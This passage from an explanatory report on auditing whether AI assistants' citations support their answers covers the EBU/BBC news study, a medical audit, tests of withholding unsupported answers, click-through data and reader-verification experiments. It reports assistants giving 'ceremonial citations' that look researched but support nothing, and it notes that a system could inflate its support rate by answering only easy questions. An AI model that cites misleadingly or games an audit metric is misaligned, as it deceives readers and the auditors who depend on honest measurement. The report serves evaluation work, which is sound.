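The sourcing grade covered unsupported claims, missing sources, and false or uncheckable statements about where information came from. Gemini accounted for most of the cases in which an assistant gave no direct link or misdescribed its source, so its 72% is not the rate at which its citations failed to support its claims. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC separates these errors, so it would be a better basis for a table of results.

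Whole-answer grading can catch problems that a claim-by-claim check might miss. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as fact. It linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called many of the references it saw "ceremonial citations", meaning they made an answer look well researched without supporting it.

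The study has some limits as a guide to ordinary use. Its prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work. The models are also old. ChatGPT was then using GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

No later round appears to have taken place. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results. The only trend comes from the answers the BBC tested, where the share with any significant issue fell from 51% in its December 2024 test to 37%. Between the two tests, the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in the models.

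### What a support score leaves out

In the audit of medical answers by Agnoli and colleagues, support had almost no correlation with scores for accuracy and completeness (0.01, or 0.06 among shorter questions). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

The researchers suggest that Google's model may rely mostly on its training, or that the pages it cites may be out of date or lack the advice doctors agree on. Omissions may be another reason. They accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and a support check can't detect missing content.

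### When to withhold an unsupported answer

A company might respond to a poor support rate by having its assistant withhold any answer that its citations don't support. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers. Before the system gave an answer, a model checked whether the cited pages supported it.

The check passed 25 of the 41 answers to multiple-choice questions, and 22 of those were right. It failed the other 16, of which 15 were also right. Giving every answer scored 37 out of 41 (0.902). Withholding the 16 unsupported answers would have reduced the score to 22 out of 41 (0.537).

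The drop was unavoidable because the test scores a blank answer the same as a wrong one, so withholding an answer can never raise the score. It can raise the score on a test that deducts points for wrong answers. The table shows how large the deduction would have to be before withholding the unsupported answers raised the score, assuming a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none.

| Unsupported answers | Right | Wrong | Withhold if a wrong answer costs more than |
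|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15 | 1 | 15 points |
| Written answers | 5 | 7 | 0.7 points |

On these figures, withholding written answers makes sense even if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. Withholding multiple-choice answers makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might with a drug dose. The samples are tiny, so the exact thresholds are unreliable, but a company could do the same calculation with a few hundred of its own answers.

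It also matters whether the model could answer correctly without the document. Chauhan's system may have drawn on published papers in its training data, but a model can't have learned a private leave policy that way. If no document mentions pay during leave, the assistant should say so and refer the employee to HR.

Before refusing, the system should check whether the citation is just misplaced. When the stakes are low, it can also give the answer and state that it found no source.

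An audit should report how often the system refuses to answer, since a system could raise its support rate by answering only easy questions. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the earlier BBC test.

### How often readers open citations

Few people seem to open the links in AI summaries. In browsing data that Pew Research Center published in July 2025, people who saw a summary on Google clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits. They clicked a link in the summary in only 1%, as PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* reported. The 1% may be slightly high, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click in the summary.

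Survey answers give a different impression. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of people across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. But only 9% used chatbots for news. Among those users, 42% said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The 4% is therefore low mostly because few people get news from chatbots, and quoting it without the 9% would be misleading.

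The 42% and Pew's 1% measure different things. Pew recorded individual visits to Google, while the survey asked chatbot users about their habits, which people may misremember or exaggerate. Chatbot users who click through often have doubts about the answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reported that 44% of them said they clicked to verify facts.

Citations can raise trust even if nobody opens them. Agnoli and colleagues cite *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 paper by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, as evidence that people trust answers with citations more. *Verified Misguidance* cites the same paper, among others, for the finding that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it. If so, a misleading citation may be worse for readers than no citation, because the lack of one would give them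 a reason for caution.

The publisher named in the citation can also lose readers' trust. The EBU and BBC report describes BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### What readers miss when they do check

A reader who opens the source may still miss a problem. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people check AI answers against their source documents and decide whether to use each sentence as it stood. The sources supported all 35 sentences but also contained evidence against 20 of them, and the right decision was to reject those 20.

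Everyone worked with three displays. The table shows how often they made the right decision about the 20 contradicted sentences.

| What the reader saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The full sources, with nothing highlighted | 27.9% |
| Supporting passages highlighted in green | 23.4% |
| Contradicting passages also highlighted in red | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the supporting passages didn't help readers find conflicts. The researchers suspect it made things worse by implying the highlighted evidence was complete, but the difference between the first two displays was small enough to be due to chance. Adding the contradicting passages more than doubled the success rate, a statistically significant difference.

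The highlights came from human annotators, so the experiment tested the displays under ideal conditions. A tool that highlighted the wrong passages would help less. Even with correct highlights, readers accepted nearly half of the contradicted sentences. Some readers may have read both passages and found the supporting one more convincing, which counted as a mistake in the study.

Most AI answers, like the second display, link only to sources that seem to support them. To help readers notice conflicts such as the one over notice periods, an assistant also has to show sources that contradict its answer.

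### What to publish

An audit report should let someone else understand the result, question it and repeat the work. It should include:

- the system, model and route tested, with the dates, language, location and search settings
- how the auditor chose the questions, with the answers and saved pages where privacy and copyright allow
- the unit of text, the rule for matching citations to claims, and the rule for partial support
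- the number of claims with each kind of failure, the number with no fault, and the total behind every percentage
- the numbers of uncited claims, citations that the auditor couldn't check, and questions that the system refused
- the register of versions, the table of source grades, and the lists of positions in documented conflicts
- the judge and its instructions, a table comparing its verdicts with human ones, and the corrected rate with its interval
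- the share of answers with at least one failure, grouped by number of citations
- any harm weights, the result without them, and the full text of the most harmful failures
- accuracy and completeness as separate results, or a clear statement that the audit didn't measure them
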